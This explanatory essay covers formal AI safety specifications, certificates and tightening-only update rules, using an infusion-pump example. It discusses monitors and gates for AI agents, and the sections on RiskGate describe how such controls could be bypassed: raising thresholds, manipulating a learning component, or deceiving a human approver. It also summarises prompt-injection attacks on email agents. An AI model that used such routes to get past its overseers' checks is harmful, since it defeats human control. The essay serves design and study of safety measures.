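# Loosening AI Safety Specifications That Are Wrong or Too Strict

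## What is an AI safety specification, and what does it mean to tighten or loosen it?

An AI safety specification is a formal statement of which behaviours or effects of an AI system are acceptable. Engineers write it in a mathematical language so a computer program can check a system against it. Designers of robots, drones and medical devices have written such statements for years. Some researchers now want to base the safety of far more capable AI systems on them.

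People will eventually want to change a specification, either because they made a mistake in writing it or because circumstances have changed. Tightening a specification makes it stricter, and loosening it makes it more permissive. Some designs allow only tightening, so that neither the AI system nor an attacker can weaken the specification. But if the specification wrongly forbids something useful, or something a person's safety depends on, its owners cannot loosen it to fix the mistake.

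### The parts of guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the name "guaranteed safe AI" to approaches that give an AI system a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour. It contrasts these with the usual practice of testing a model and inviting people to break it, which can reveal unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none remains. The guarantee depends on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a certificate, which is checkable evidence such as a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

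Definition 3.1 of the paper sets a condition for each component. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee, which can range from a full proof to an assurance that an estimate converges on the right answer as computing time grows. The world model should cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err towards including too much.

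The world model matters because most harm happens outside the machine. Without one, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but people usually care about how those outputs affect somebody. Nobody can put a probability on everything in the outside world, so the framework lets the model return a set of probability distributions when choosing a single one would require more knowledge than anyone has.

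An appendix to the paper puts this in symbols. A policy π is a rule that turns everything the system has observed and done so far into a distribution over its next action. A specification φ gives each pair of policy π and world model m a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that someone comes to harm. The verifier computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible set, for example all values up to one in 100,000.

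Engineers can already apply this framework to narrow devices and some software, but for other systems it remains a research aim. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything people might want in any context. Engineers routinely produce level 3 specifications, which are written by hand and cover limited, tractable properties. But according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current methods cannot support strong assurances about the behaviour of general-purpose frontier models.

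### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59m into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. David Dalrymple, the first author of the framework paper, was the programme's first director. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), an early version of the programme's thesis, proposed building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the consequences of an autonomous agent's possible actions and keeps the agent within agreed specifications. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would create a global scientific consensus on using frontier AI only under such arrangements. In his simplified game-theoretic model, rival developers could rationally agree to this if the approach took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime.

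In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said the agency had dropped its plan to develop specialised machine-learning systems for the workflow because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities soon anyway. Nora Ammann then succeeded him as director. In version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely". The £18m once earmarked for machine learning now funds tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software and designs. The wider aim is a more resilient society, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, describes eight new projects, worth £22m in total, that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

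The new plan relies heavily on specifications. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A small, simple checker can confirm a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found it. But people have to judge whether the specification sets the right requirements, because no comparable checker can confirm that. Whoever can change the specification can change what every later proof guarantees.

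Ammann also makes it a research aim to develop workflows in which people and AI systems revise models, specifications and guarantees as they learn more. ARIA had a similar aim at the start of the programme. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from April, it wanted stakeholders to adjust specifications continually, and asked for a form of version control under which a small change to a component would need only a small change to the proof certificates. As worded, these aims do not distinguish between updates that make a specification stricter and updates that weaken it, although the difference is large for certificates.

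### Tightening, loosening and mixed correction

In an invented example, an AI system controls an infusion pump that delivers a drug into a patient's bloodstream. The setting is realistic enough, since Ammann lists medical-device controllers among the systems that the programme would like to model formally. The pump's specification permits any rate from 2 to 10 units an hour. Below 2, the drug doesn't treat the patient effectively, and above 10, it may poison them.

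The simplest way to treat a specification is as the set S of behaviours it permits. For the pump, a behaviour is the sequence of rates it delivers during a treatment, and S contains every sequence that stays between 2 and 10. Suppose someone replaces S with a new set S′.

- The change is a tightening if S′ lies inside S and is smaller. Everything the new specification permits, the old one permitted too.
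- It is a loosening if S lies inside S′ and S′ is larger. The new specification permits everything the old one did, and more.
- It is a mixed correction if neither set contains the other, so that the change permits some behaviours that S forbade and forbids some that S permitted.

Changing the range from 2–10 to 2–8 tightens it, and changing it from 2–10 to 2–12 loosens it. If doctors learn that the drug does nothing below 4 units an hour and that patients tolerate 12, they will want the range 4–12, which is a mixed correction. Any mixed correction can be split into a tightening followed by a loosening. Here, the tightening changes 2–10 to 4–10, the part that both versions permit, and the loosening then changes 4–10 to 4–12.

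A meta-specification is a rule about which people or systems may change a specification and what changes they may make. The tightening-only rule is a meta-specification under which no change may permit a behaviour that was previously forbidden. Under this rule, the doctors could make the first half of their correction but not the second, which would leave the pump at 4 to 10.

The wording of a change doesn't reliably show whether it tightens or loosens a specification. Suppose the hospital adds a condition, so that the limits now apply only "while the patient is asleep". The text is longer and sounds more careful, but the specification is looser because the pump may now do anything while the patient is awake. The same can happen in formal specifications. Dalrymple's thesis describes the properties of interest as conditional statements: if a condition A holds at one time, then the probability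 of B at a later time lies within a certain range. Making A harder to satisfy loosens the specification, because the requirement on B then covers fewer situations. Making B harder to satisfy tightens the specification if the range sets a minimum probability, for instance that the patient receives an effective dose, but loosens it if the range sets a maximum. For example, a narrower definition of "injured" in a specification that limits injuries lets more systems pass, even if the limit stays the same.

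Probabilities need one more step. No single sequence of pump rates has a probability of harm in the sense that matters here; a policy for choosing the rates has one. So where the specification limits a probability, the permitted set is a set of policies. For a limit p and a world model m, it is

S(p) = { π : the probability of harm under π, according to m, is at most p }.

If q is larger than p, every policy in S(p) also belongs to S(q), because a probability that is at most p is also at most q. Raising the allowed probability of harm therefore never forbids a policy that was allowed before. It is a loosening whenever at least one policy has a probability of harm above p but no higher than q. Suppose the hospital raises the limit for serious overdose from one in 100,000 treatments to one in 10,000. A control policy with a risk of three in 100,000, which was unacceptable before the change,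 becomes acceptable even though the dose limits stay the same.

A change to the world model can have the same effect even if the specification stays the same. Under ARIA's 2024 call, the probability of harm has to stay within the limit for every model in a class, not just one, because nobody knows which model is right. Suppose the class for the pump includes a model of patients whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. If someone removes that model, policies that were rejected only because they were too dangerous for those patients will pass. A meta-specification that governs only the specification's text would not prevent this.

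Small loosenings also add up. Ten changes that each raise the pump's upper limit by half a unit take it from 10 to 15 units an hour, though each looks minor compared with the previous version. So it helps to keep the original, or baseline, specification on record and measure the total change from it.

### What a change does to an existing certificate

A certificate is evidence that one system meets one specification under one world model. Dalrymple's thesis takes the idea from the theory of certifying algorithms, which return an answer with enough information for a very simple program to confirm that the answer is correct. For the pump, the certificate might be a proof that C, the set of behaviours its controller can produce, lies inside S.

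After a loosening, S lies inside S′. Since C lies inside S, it also lies inside S′, so the old proof needs only one more step, showing that S′ contains S. For example, a proof that a pump always stays between 2 and 10 units an hour also proves that it stays between 2 and 12. Similarly, a proof that serious overdose happens at most once in 100,000 treatments also proves that it happens at most once in 10,000. The extra step is trivial for two ranges of numbers, but it can take substantial work for specifications in a rich logic. In either case, nobody has to examine the controller again. Loosening also lets systems that failed the old specification obtain a certificate, such as a controller that sometimes reaches 11 units an hour.

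Tightening, by contrast, can require a new proof, because C can lie inside S without lying inside a smaller S′. If the hospital cuts the range to 2 to 8, a controller that sometimes delivers 9 no longer complies. A controller that has never gone above 7 may still comply, but a certificate that covers only the range 2 to 10 doesn't establish this, so the hospital needs a new proof even though the controller hasn't changed. ARIA's wish for certificates that change in small steps matters most here. A mixed correction also requires a new proof that the controller avoids the newly forbidden behaviours.

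| New range (units an hour) | Kind of change | Certificate for 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | Tightening | Does not cover the new range; the hospital needs a proof that the rate never exceeds 8 |
| 2 to 12 | Loosening | Still sufficient |
| 4 to 12 | Mixed correction | Does not cover the new range; the hospital needs a proof that the rate never falls below 4 |

A system can fail to get a certificate because the verifier's proof is too weak, even when the specification is not too strict. Suppose a controller's true risk of serious overdose is 8 in a million and the limit is 10 in a million, but the best bound the verifier can establish is 20 in a million. The controller fails even though it meets the limit. Loosening the limit would let it pass, but a better proof would too, without weakening the protection for patients.

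A certificate also depends on the accuracy of its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a pump that adjusts its rate once a minute for a day, n is 1,440. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 99.86%, and narrowing the dose range does not change it.

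A mistaken tightening tends to be noticed because existing certificates stop covering the specification and somebody has to find out why. A mistaken loosening is harder for overseers to catch, since every existing certificate remains valid. The verifier only checks systems against the specification, so it cannot detect that the specification itself has become worse.

How soon a loosening affects anyone depends on whether the specification is checked only before approval or also during operation. If engineers use it only to approve a finished controller, the approved pump behaves as before, and the danger begins with the next controller they submit. Dalrymple's thesis also describes systems with a built-in fast verifier, which checks proposed actions during operation and switches control to a more cautious backup policy when a check fails. Suppose the pump has such a verifier and its controller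 requests 11 units an hour. If the specified range is 2 to 10, the verifier rejects the request and the backup policy sets a lower rate. Once someone loosens the range to 2 to 12, the pump delivers 11 units an hour the next time the controller requests it, and the pump as a whole still provably meets its specification.

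## Why would a system be allowed only to tighten its specification?

An AI system that runs for months may have to adjust its own limits faster than people can review each change. Suppose the hospital adds a software component, the updater, that changes the pump's permitted range based on the patient's records. After a lab result shows that the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly, the updater might narrow the range from 2–10 to 2–8 units an hour. After reading a forged note in a doctor's name, it might widen the range to 2–15. A tightening-only rule allows only the first change, so the forged note cannot push the dose above 10 even if nobody notices the forgery.

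### The integrity argument

The argument for the rule assumes that someone may deceive the updater. AI agents read emails, web pages and the output of other programs, and attackers can plant instructions or false claims in any of these. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the email if the claim is true and ignore it if the claim is false, but it may not have the evidence to tell which.

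They also tested existing defences on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one email of each pair, the clause claimed that the agent already had authority to act. Two detectors made by Meta, which saw only the emails, did about as well as guessing at telling the two apart. In another experiment, an automated attacker that tailored its claims to the context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while static attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. An updater of safety specifications that reads the same kinds of material would probably have the same weakness, though neither experiment tested one.

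The rest of the argument is logic. If the baseline specification permits the set S₀ and every later change is a tightening, then

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ,

where ⊇ means "contains". Anything that Sₙ permits, S₀ permitted too. The reasons for the changes appear nowhere in this chain, so it holds even if an attacker chose every one of them. Deceiving the updater can therefore make the system less useful, but it cannot win permission for anything new.

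Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, prove a version of this for AI agents that keep learning after deployment. The operator sets a ceiling on the effects an agent may have, such as which files it may write to, and a gate checks every proposed action against that ceiling. The agent may draw its own lessons from past refusals. A badly mistaken lesson can make it "timid or inefficient", they write, but cannot take it past the ceiling. Over n checks, the probability that the agent ever exceeds the ceiling is at most

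δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash.

The three terms bound the probabilities that the gate misjudges an action, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone swaps the approved policy for another with the same cryptographic fingerprint. None of the terms depends on what the agent has learned.

The proof assumes that the learning parts of the agent cannot write to the ceiling, the gate's code or the store of operator signatures. It also depends on a strict definition of tightening. The agent can make a pure tightening on its own, but any other change requires the operator's signature. This includes a correction that both tightens and loosens the specification, however much it forbids.

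The guarantee depends on how reliable the gate is. Qin and colleagues tried 32 attacks on several versions of the gate. One version, which checked for forbidden names and stated intentions, let through three quarters of the attacks. The strongest version, which tracked each effect as the program ran, let none through. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built a reliable gate for arbitrary commands and generated scripts.

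"Safe" in this argument also means only that the system does nothing the baseline specification forbade. If the baseline permits something harmful, the rule leaves it permitted. The argument also assumes that doing less is harmless. An attacker who persuades the updater to cut the pump's range to 2–3 units an hour stays within the baseline, but a patient who needs 6 goes without effective treatment.

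### A controller that can only tighten or stop

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) builds the integrity argument into a design for supervising AI agents that carry out tasks such as bank transfers. Its software, RiskGate, is meant to allow an action only when the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds an estimated bound on unobserved risk by a safety margin. The bound has three parts: drift in the agent's behaviour, systematic differences in how the system treats groups of people, and dangers that appear only across a sequence of actions.

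The framework requires continuous monitoring, anticipation of violations before they happen, and a property called monotonic restriction, or P3. P3 is a tightening-only rule. If V is the set of conditions in which the agent may keep operating, then every intervention must satisfy

V(after) ⊆ V(before).

A controller called the Autopilot puts P3 into practice. It adjusts four thresholds: two for drift, one for bias and one for an emergency kill switch. If u stands for the current thresholds, the Autopilot may choose from

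{ u′ : u′ ≤ u } ∪ { STOP }.

The Autopilot can leave the thresholds alone, lower any of them to tighten the specification, or stop the agent and hand control to people. It tightens when an overall health score (from −1 to +1) falls below 0.3, when the trend suggests the score will soon reach zero, or when the agent has already broken a constraint. It stops the agent if a constraint is about to fail and the relevant threshold cannot go lower. Marín and Chaudhary prove that the Autopilot always has a permitted move, but they call the theorem "deliberately weak" because that move may be to stop the agent.

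P3 is there to block an attack on the thresholds themselves. RiskGate measures drift as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a number of bits that grows as the agent's recent actions depart from a reference pattern. It then calculates how much room is left below the threshold τ:

d = (τ − drift) / τ.

In one of the paper's worked examples, τ is 0.085 bits. If an agent's drift reaches 0.10 bits, d is about −0.18 and RiskGate blocks the agent's actions. If an attacker could get τ raised to 0.20 bits, the same behavior would give a d of 0.50, well inside the region that RiskGate classes as safe. Under P3 the Autopilot cannot raise τ, so this attack fails whatever evidence the attacker supplies.

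P3's limits on the thresholds do not stop an attacker who never needs a higher one. In another worked example, someone attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each just under the $5,000 at which a second person must approve. After four transfers, the measured drift is 0.00184 bits, far below its threshold. A separate check on the whole sequence blocks the fifth transfer.

These examples are calculations with assumed numbers. Marín and Chaudhary report no empirical evaluation, and so no measured detection rates, false-alarm rates or comparisons with other systems. They call P3 the "weakest theoretical link" among their three properties. It rules out one known attack by construction, but they have no bound on how badly an attacker could distort the risk estimates by manipulating what RiskGate observes. They prove that no stage of the decision process can relax an earlier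 restriction, but only for a single evaluation that runs step by step. For many evaluations running at once, they give an informal argument.

Another part of RiskGate seems to conflict with P3. A learning algorithm tries different drift thresholds and favours those that score best. Marín and Chaudhary describe it as a slow, "P3-compatible" way to reduce restriction, but raising a threshold lets the agent operate in conditions where it previously could not, which P3 forbids. The scoring also penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed anomaly, which favours looser thresholds. An attacker who could influence the outcomes the algorithm learns from might therefore bypass the Autopilot. The kill switch reverts to conservative fixed thresholds if the algorithm becomes unstable, but slow, steady manipulation might not look unstable.

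### Can someone undo a mistaken tightening?

Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the Autopilot cannot correct itself when it is too strict. They accept this because they regard being too strict and being too permissive as "structurally asymmetric" errors. A person can review and reverse a decision to block a legitimate operation, but when a system is too permissive, the stolen data has gone or the fraudulent payment has settled before anyone can intervene. On this view, a designer who has to risk one of these errors should risk being too strict.

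However, Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that once the Autopilot has tightened a threshold by lowering it, the controller has no permitted way to raise it again. A mistaken tightening can be reversed only if someone outside the controller has the authority to loosen the threshold, notices the problem and acts in time. Without such a person, each mistaken tightening makes the system permanently stricter.

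The paper describes a feedback loop through which this could happen. A system with little data about a group of customers sets stricter thresholds for them and so blocks more of their requests. It records those blocks as further anomalies, which seem to justify the strict thresholds. A controller bound by P3 cannot relax the thresholds to break the loop, so those customers depend on someone outside the system to do it.

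Loosening a rule again may not undo the harm it did while it was too strict. If the hospital restores the pump's range on Tuesday, the patient has still missed Monday's treatment. Marín and Chaudhary list medical authorisations among the decisions with immediate consequences, and use these decisions to argue that a system must anticipate violations. But wrongly refusing an urgent treatment can also do immediate harm. Mistakes from being too permissive can sometimes be reversed, because a bank may recover a payment or an administrator may withdraw a permission before anyone uses it. Permissive mistakes are plausibly harder to reverse than strict ones for stolen data and many kinds of fraud, but this depends on the action and doesn't follow from the structure of the controller. The difference affects how much evidence a loosening should require.

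Relying on an outside person also brings back part of the original problem. Marín and Chaudhary criticise emergency overrides because an attacker who steals the right credentials can loosen the defences while they still appear to be on. Yet their remedy for over-restriction is a human adjustment, and an attacker can also deceive that person or steal their credentials. The tightening-only rule therefore moves the point of attack from the updater to whoever can overrule it. This can still improve security, because the updater may process thousands of messages a day, whereas an approver handles a few requests, can take longer over each, and can telephone the doctor whose name is on the note.

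Other designs apply the one-way rule only to an outer limit. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) let an agent's authority shrink freely. It can grow again when the evidence meets specified conditions, but only below a fixed ceiling that the agent's own evidence cannot raise.

### Two precedents from computing

Computer security has used one-way restrictions for years. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a digital credential, called a macaroon, that gives its holder access to an online service, subject to conditions called caveats. Any holder can narrow that access by adding caveats, without contacting the service, and then pass the narrower macaroon on to someone else.

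The design relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right code, and the code does not reveal the key. Suppose a storage service keeps data in numbered chunks and has a secret root key K. It creates a macaroon for all the chunks, and two holders in turn narrow it:

- Full access: s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
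- Only chunks 100 to 500: s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "chunks 100 to 500")
- Only reading, from those chunks: s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

Each code serves as the key for the next, and a macaroon carries only the last one. Someone who receives the third macaroon has s₂ and the list of caveats, and can add another caveat by using s₂ as a key. To remove "read only", they would need s₁, which they cannot work out from s₂. When they make a request, the storage service recomputes the chain from K and checks that the result matches the code in the macaroon. It also checks that the request satisfies every caveat. Adding "chunks 1 to 1,000" would therefore not widen access, since the limit of 100 to 500 would still apply.

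A holder who needs wider access has to get a different macaroon, either from the service or from someone who holds a less restricted one. Narrowing a macaroon creates a new credential and leaves the old one valid, so someone who passes on a read-only version can still write to the data. The method therefore limits what a recipient can do if deceived, but not what a deceived sender can do.

Designers of AI agents now use the same mechanism. In *CAPMAS* (2026), a system for delegating privileges among several agents, a manager agent restricts a credential to read-only access before giving it to the database agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) names macaroons as the closest precedent for its model of delegated authority.

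The operating system OpenBSD has a one-way restriction on running programs. Its pledge call, documented in the manual page *PLEDGE(2)*, divides the system's functions into about three dozen groups, such as reading files or using the network. A program lists the groups it will need and loses access to the rest. If it later tries to use a function it gave up, the operating system usually kills it. The program can call pledge again to give up more access, but a call that asks for more fails. So an attacker who takes over a program after it has given up network access cannot use pledge to get that access back.

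Wider permissions can return if a program has kept the right to launch other programs, because by default those programs run with no pledge restrictions. This lets each program begin with the access it needs, but an attacker could exploit it. To prevent that, the first program can set limits in advance on anything it launches, and it cannot loosen those limits later.

If a macaroon is too restrictive, the storage service can issue a new one, and if a program gives up too much through pledge, a user can restart it to restore its permissions. Both fixes are quick and easy, so an excessive restriction rarely does lasting damage. An AI system that can only tighten its specification has no such remedy unless its designers provide one, for instance through approved expansions.

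## What happens under a tightening-only rule when the specification is wrong?

A tightening-only rule preserves a baseline specification's protections, but also its mistaken prohibitions. The specification's owners can tighten it if it permits too much, but no series of tightenings will allow a behaviour it wrongly forbids. How much harm this does depends on how far the behaviours the specification permits overlap with those it should permit.

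### What tightening can repair

Let S be the set of behaviours that the specification permits, and R the set that it should permit. Under the rule, the owners can only remove behaviours from S, so the best they can reach is S ∩ R, the behaviours in both sets. Any other subset of S either permits something harmful or forbids something legitimate that S permits. Behaviours in R but not in S stay forbidden.

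The infusion pump's specification permits 2 to 10 units an hour. The table shows how far its owners can correct this range under a tightening-only rule if they learn that a different one is right.

| Right range (units an hour) | Best range that tightening can reach | Doses that stay wrongly forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 | None |
| 4 to 14 | 4 to 10 | Above 10, up to 14 |
| 12 to 14 | None | 12 to 14 |

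If the right range is 4 to 8, the specification was only too loose, and tightening fully repairs it. If the right range is 4 to 14, tightening removes the uselessly low doses, but patients who need 12 units still get at most 10. Because a behaviour is a whole sequence of rates, the specification also excludes any treatment that goes above 10 even briefly, such as one that needs 6 units for most of the day and 12 for a single hour.

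If the hospital switched to a weaker solution of the drug, the right range might become 12 to 14. Every rate the specification permits would then be too low. If the owners left the specification unchanged, the verifier would keep certifying controllers that undertreat every patient. If they added the new range as a further requirement, the rate would have to be both between 2 and 10 and between 12 and 14, which is impossible, so no working controller could get a certificate. Further tightening could not fix this, because tightening only removes permitted rates and none would be left.

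### Duties, definitions and conflicts

A specification can also require an action. Suppose the pump must raise its rate to at least 6 units within a minute whenever the patient's heart rate passes 130. Doctors then discover that this increase is dangerous for people with a particular heart condition. Removing the requirement for these patients would let the pump stay at 4 units, which the specification currently forbids. That makes the change a loosening, so the tightening-only rule blocks it, even though the pump would do less.

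A mistaken duty can be worse than a mistaken ban, because it makes the pump deliver a dose that injures the patient rather than withhold one that would have helped. The verifier also rejects any controller that withholds the harmful dose. The doctors could add a rule that these patients never receive more than 5 units, since that is a tightening. But no controller could satisfy both rules once such a patient's heart rate passed 130, because the original rule would still require at least 6 units.

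Other errors lie in a predicate, the part of a specification that defines when a condition holds. Engineers usually have to define it by something a machine can measure, which may not match what they care about. Legislators have the same problem. *The governance misspecification problem*, an article on rules for new technologies, uses two terms from the legal philosopher Schauer. A rule is overinclusive if it covers conduct it should leave alone, and underinclusive if it misses conduct it should cover.

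One of the article's examples is a 1967 treaty that banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a missile that left its orbital path before completing a circle of the earth, so it did not count as being in orbit. In 1979 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on a stricter ban. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, by contrast, was too strict. Read literally, it made breaking a website's terms of service a crime, and prosecutors charged several people on that basis before the courts narrowed its meaning. A tightening-only rule would have allowed the stricter ban but not the narrower reading of the statute.

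Definitions are often too broad in some ways and too narrow in others. Suppose the pump may deliver no more than 6 units while the patient is asleep, and its software counts anyone who has not moved for ten minutes as asleep. The limit then applies to people who lie awake without moving and misses people who toss in their sleep. A better definition would exclude the first group and include the second. The tightening-only rule allows only the inclusion, so the limit would cover everyone who counts as asleep under either definition.

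The word can also appear in a permission, such as one that lets the pump go above 8 units only while the patient is asleep. After the correction, only patients who count as asleep under both definitions can receive the higher dose. In both examples, the corrected specification is stricter than it would have been under either definition alone.

Requirements can also conflict when each is sensible on its own. One team of doctors might require at least 5 units for patients who weigh more than 100 kilograms, and another might allow no more than 4 for patients with failing kidneys. No dose then meets both requirements for a heavy patient with failing kidneys. If the world model includes such patients, the verifier rejects every controller. If the model leaves them out, the verifier may certify a controller, and the conflict first appears when such a patient needs a dose. Someone has to decide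 which requirement to weaken for these patients, and either choice is a loosening.

### When stopping is unsafe

The Autopilot that Marín and Chaudhary describe is always allowed to stop the agent and hand control to people. Stopping an agent that makes bank transfers usually causes a delay, but stopping the pump means it delivers 0 units an hour, which is below the specified minimum of 2. The pump's specification therefore forbids stopping. Under a tightening-only rule, nobody could add an exception later, so the designers would have had to include one from the start.

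Whether that exception is safe depends on what happens before a person takes over. A nurse on the ward may answer the pump's alarm within a minute, but a patient using the pump at home may sleep through it and go hours without the drug. Stopping some machines is dangerous immediately. For example, a drone that cuts its motors in flight falls on whatever is below.

Engineers deal with this by choosing a fallback action, such as landing the drone or holding the pump at 4 units. They base that choice on the same knowledge as the rest of the specification, so it can be wrong for the same reasons. If the hospital has switched to the weaker solution and patients need 12 units, holding the pump at 4 undertreats them too. So a designer who relies on stopping has to show that inaction is harmless in each situation where the system might stop, for as long as help may take to arrive.

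### How small errors add up

A single mistaken tightening may do little damage, but a system that adjusts its own limits may make hundreds. Suppose, for illustration, that each tightening wrongly removes 2% of the remaining legitimate uses. After n tightenings, the share left is 0.98ⁿ, which is about half after 35 tightenings and about 36% after 50.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If each tightening removes 1% of the remaining uses, about 61% survive 50 tightenings, but if each removes 5%, only about 8% survive. The result also depends on how the errors overlap. If each of the 50 tightenings wrongly forbids 2% of the original uses, 98% survive when it is always the same 2%, and none survive when it is a different 2% each time.

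Under a tightening-only rule, every error makes the specification stricter, whereas some errors would cancel out if the system could also loosen it. A loosening procedure can make a large difference even if it misses some errors. In the 2% illustration, suppose reviewers could reverse nine in ten of the mistaken removals before the next tightening. Each step would then cause a net loss of 0.2% of legitimate uses, and about 90% would remain after 50 steps.

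As with small loosenings, reviewers may miss the trend unless they compare each version with the baseline. Even then, an average can hide which users are most affected. Marín and Chaudhary describe a feedback loop in which a system grows steadily stricter with customers it has little data about. Such a loop would concentrate the lost uses among those customers.

### How often specifications are wrong

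Software engineers found errors in formal specifications long before anyone proposed using such specifications for advanced AI. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that spread work across several computers and whose developers had proved their software correct. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified software to its surroundings, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. They found none in the verified protocols.

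In both specification errors, the specification was too weak. The IronFleet system carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off the code that removed duplicates, and the damaged program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and had not set out to prove that property. The other error was a check that only repeated the condition it was meant to test, so it could never fail.

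Tightening the specification would fix both. But a study of finished systems tends to find weak specifications and miss overly strict ones. If a specification is too strict, a correct program fails verification, and its developers have to fix the specification, usually by loosening it, before they can finish. Under a tightening-only rule, they would notice the fault just as quickly but would not be allowed to correct it.

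More recently, *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models make errors when they write specifications. It gave six models 581 problems from a programming competition and asked for formal specifications instead of solutions. It then tested each specification against valid and invalid inputs and against correct and incorrect outputs. Many of these tests came from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. The rates were 57.8% and 51.1% for two other leading commercial models, and between 21.5% and 25.5% for three open-weight models.

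On 17.6% of problems, Gemini's specification failed to accept at least one valid input or correct output. On another 4.6%, it accepted everything it should have but also something it should have rejected. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.3-Codex are 23.4% and 18.8%. These figures only partly separate specifications that are too strict from those that are too loose. The first group includes specifications that would not compile, and a specification that wrongly excludes a valid input may place no requirement on what the program does with it. Still, some specifications were plainly too strict. In one case, Gemini described the acceptable answers in such a complicated way that it ruled out correct ones.

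In a simpler example of such an error from the same work, a program searches a sorted list for a number and should return its position, or −1 if the number is missing. The faulty specification accepts only positions where the number appears, so no output satisfies it when the number is missing. Tightening the specification cannot add −1 to the permitted answers.

Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a working program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification, so not all the errors came from misunderstanding the problems. Asking the model to judge its own specifications helped only partly, since it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

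People often write a specification for a system that already exists and may itself be faulty. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a written requirement and a C program that failed to meet it, without telling them that the program was wrong. A faithful specification should make such a program fail verification. Each model wrote specifications that the study classified as faithful for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs.

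Across the three models, 185 specifications let a faulty program pass. Wang and colleagues attribute 74 of these to weakness and 111 to the model following the program's mistake. Tightening can repair a specification that is only too weak. But one that states the faulty behaviour as the requirement may also forbid the correct behaviour, just as the pump's range of 2 to 10 forbids 12, and the owners then need a mixed correction.

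The figure of about a quarter probably understates what current models can do. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, and their automatic method could not classify many of the more complicated specifications. For GPT-5.5, the unclassified ones made up 42% of the specifications with valid syntax, and some may have been right. When the models revised their drafts using the verifier's feedback, the overall share of faithful specifications rose from 25% to 29%, though GPT-5.5 did slightly worse.

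*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower success rate for TLA+, a language engineers use to describe distributed systems. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of attempts passed an automatic checker. This is weaker evidence, because most of the models were small or old and some failures came from how the testing tools were set up.

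Human review does not catch every error either. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a test for AI programmers built from 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications, all of which people had reviewed. AI agents could also submit a formal proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs revealed several errors that the reviewers had missed, and the team could then loosen or tighten the specifications as needed.

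All these measurements concern software, where the requirements are unusually clear. Competition problems come with an exact definition of a correct answer. Most of the effects that an AI safety specification would have to cover have no such definition, so the error rates there could well be higher. However, a team of experts with months to spend on one specification should do better than a model working alone for an hour.

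### Key pinning: owners locked out of their own websites

Some websites have used a security restriction that their owners could not always undo. When someone visits a website, the browser checks a certificate that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. Browsers trust many organisations, called certificate authorities, to issue these certificates. An attacker who deceives or breaks into any one of these authorities can obtain a false certificate and impersonate the site.

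HTTP Public Key Pinning let a site reduce this risk. As http.dev's *Public-Key-Pins* explains, the site sent the browser fingerprints of acceptable keys and told it how long to remember them. During that period, the browser refused to connect unless the site's certificate chain included at least one of those keys. Pinning was therefore a tightening, because the browser now accepted only a few of the keys it would otherwise have accepted for the site.

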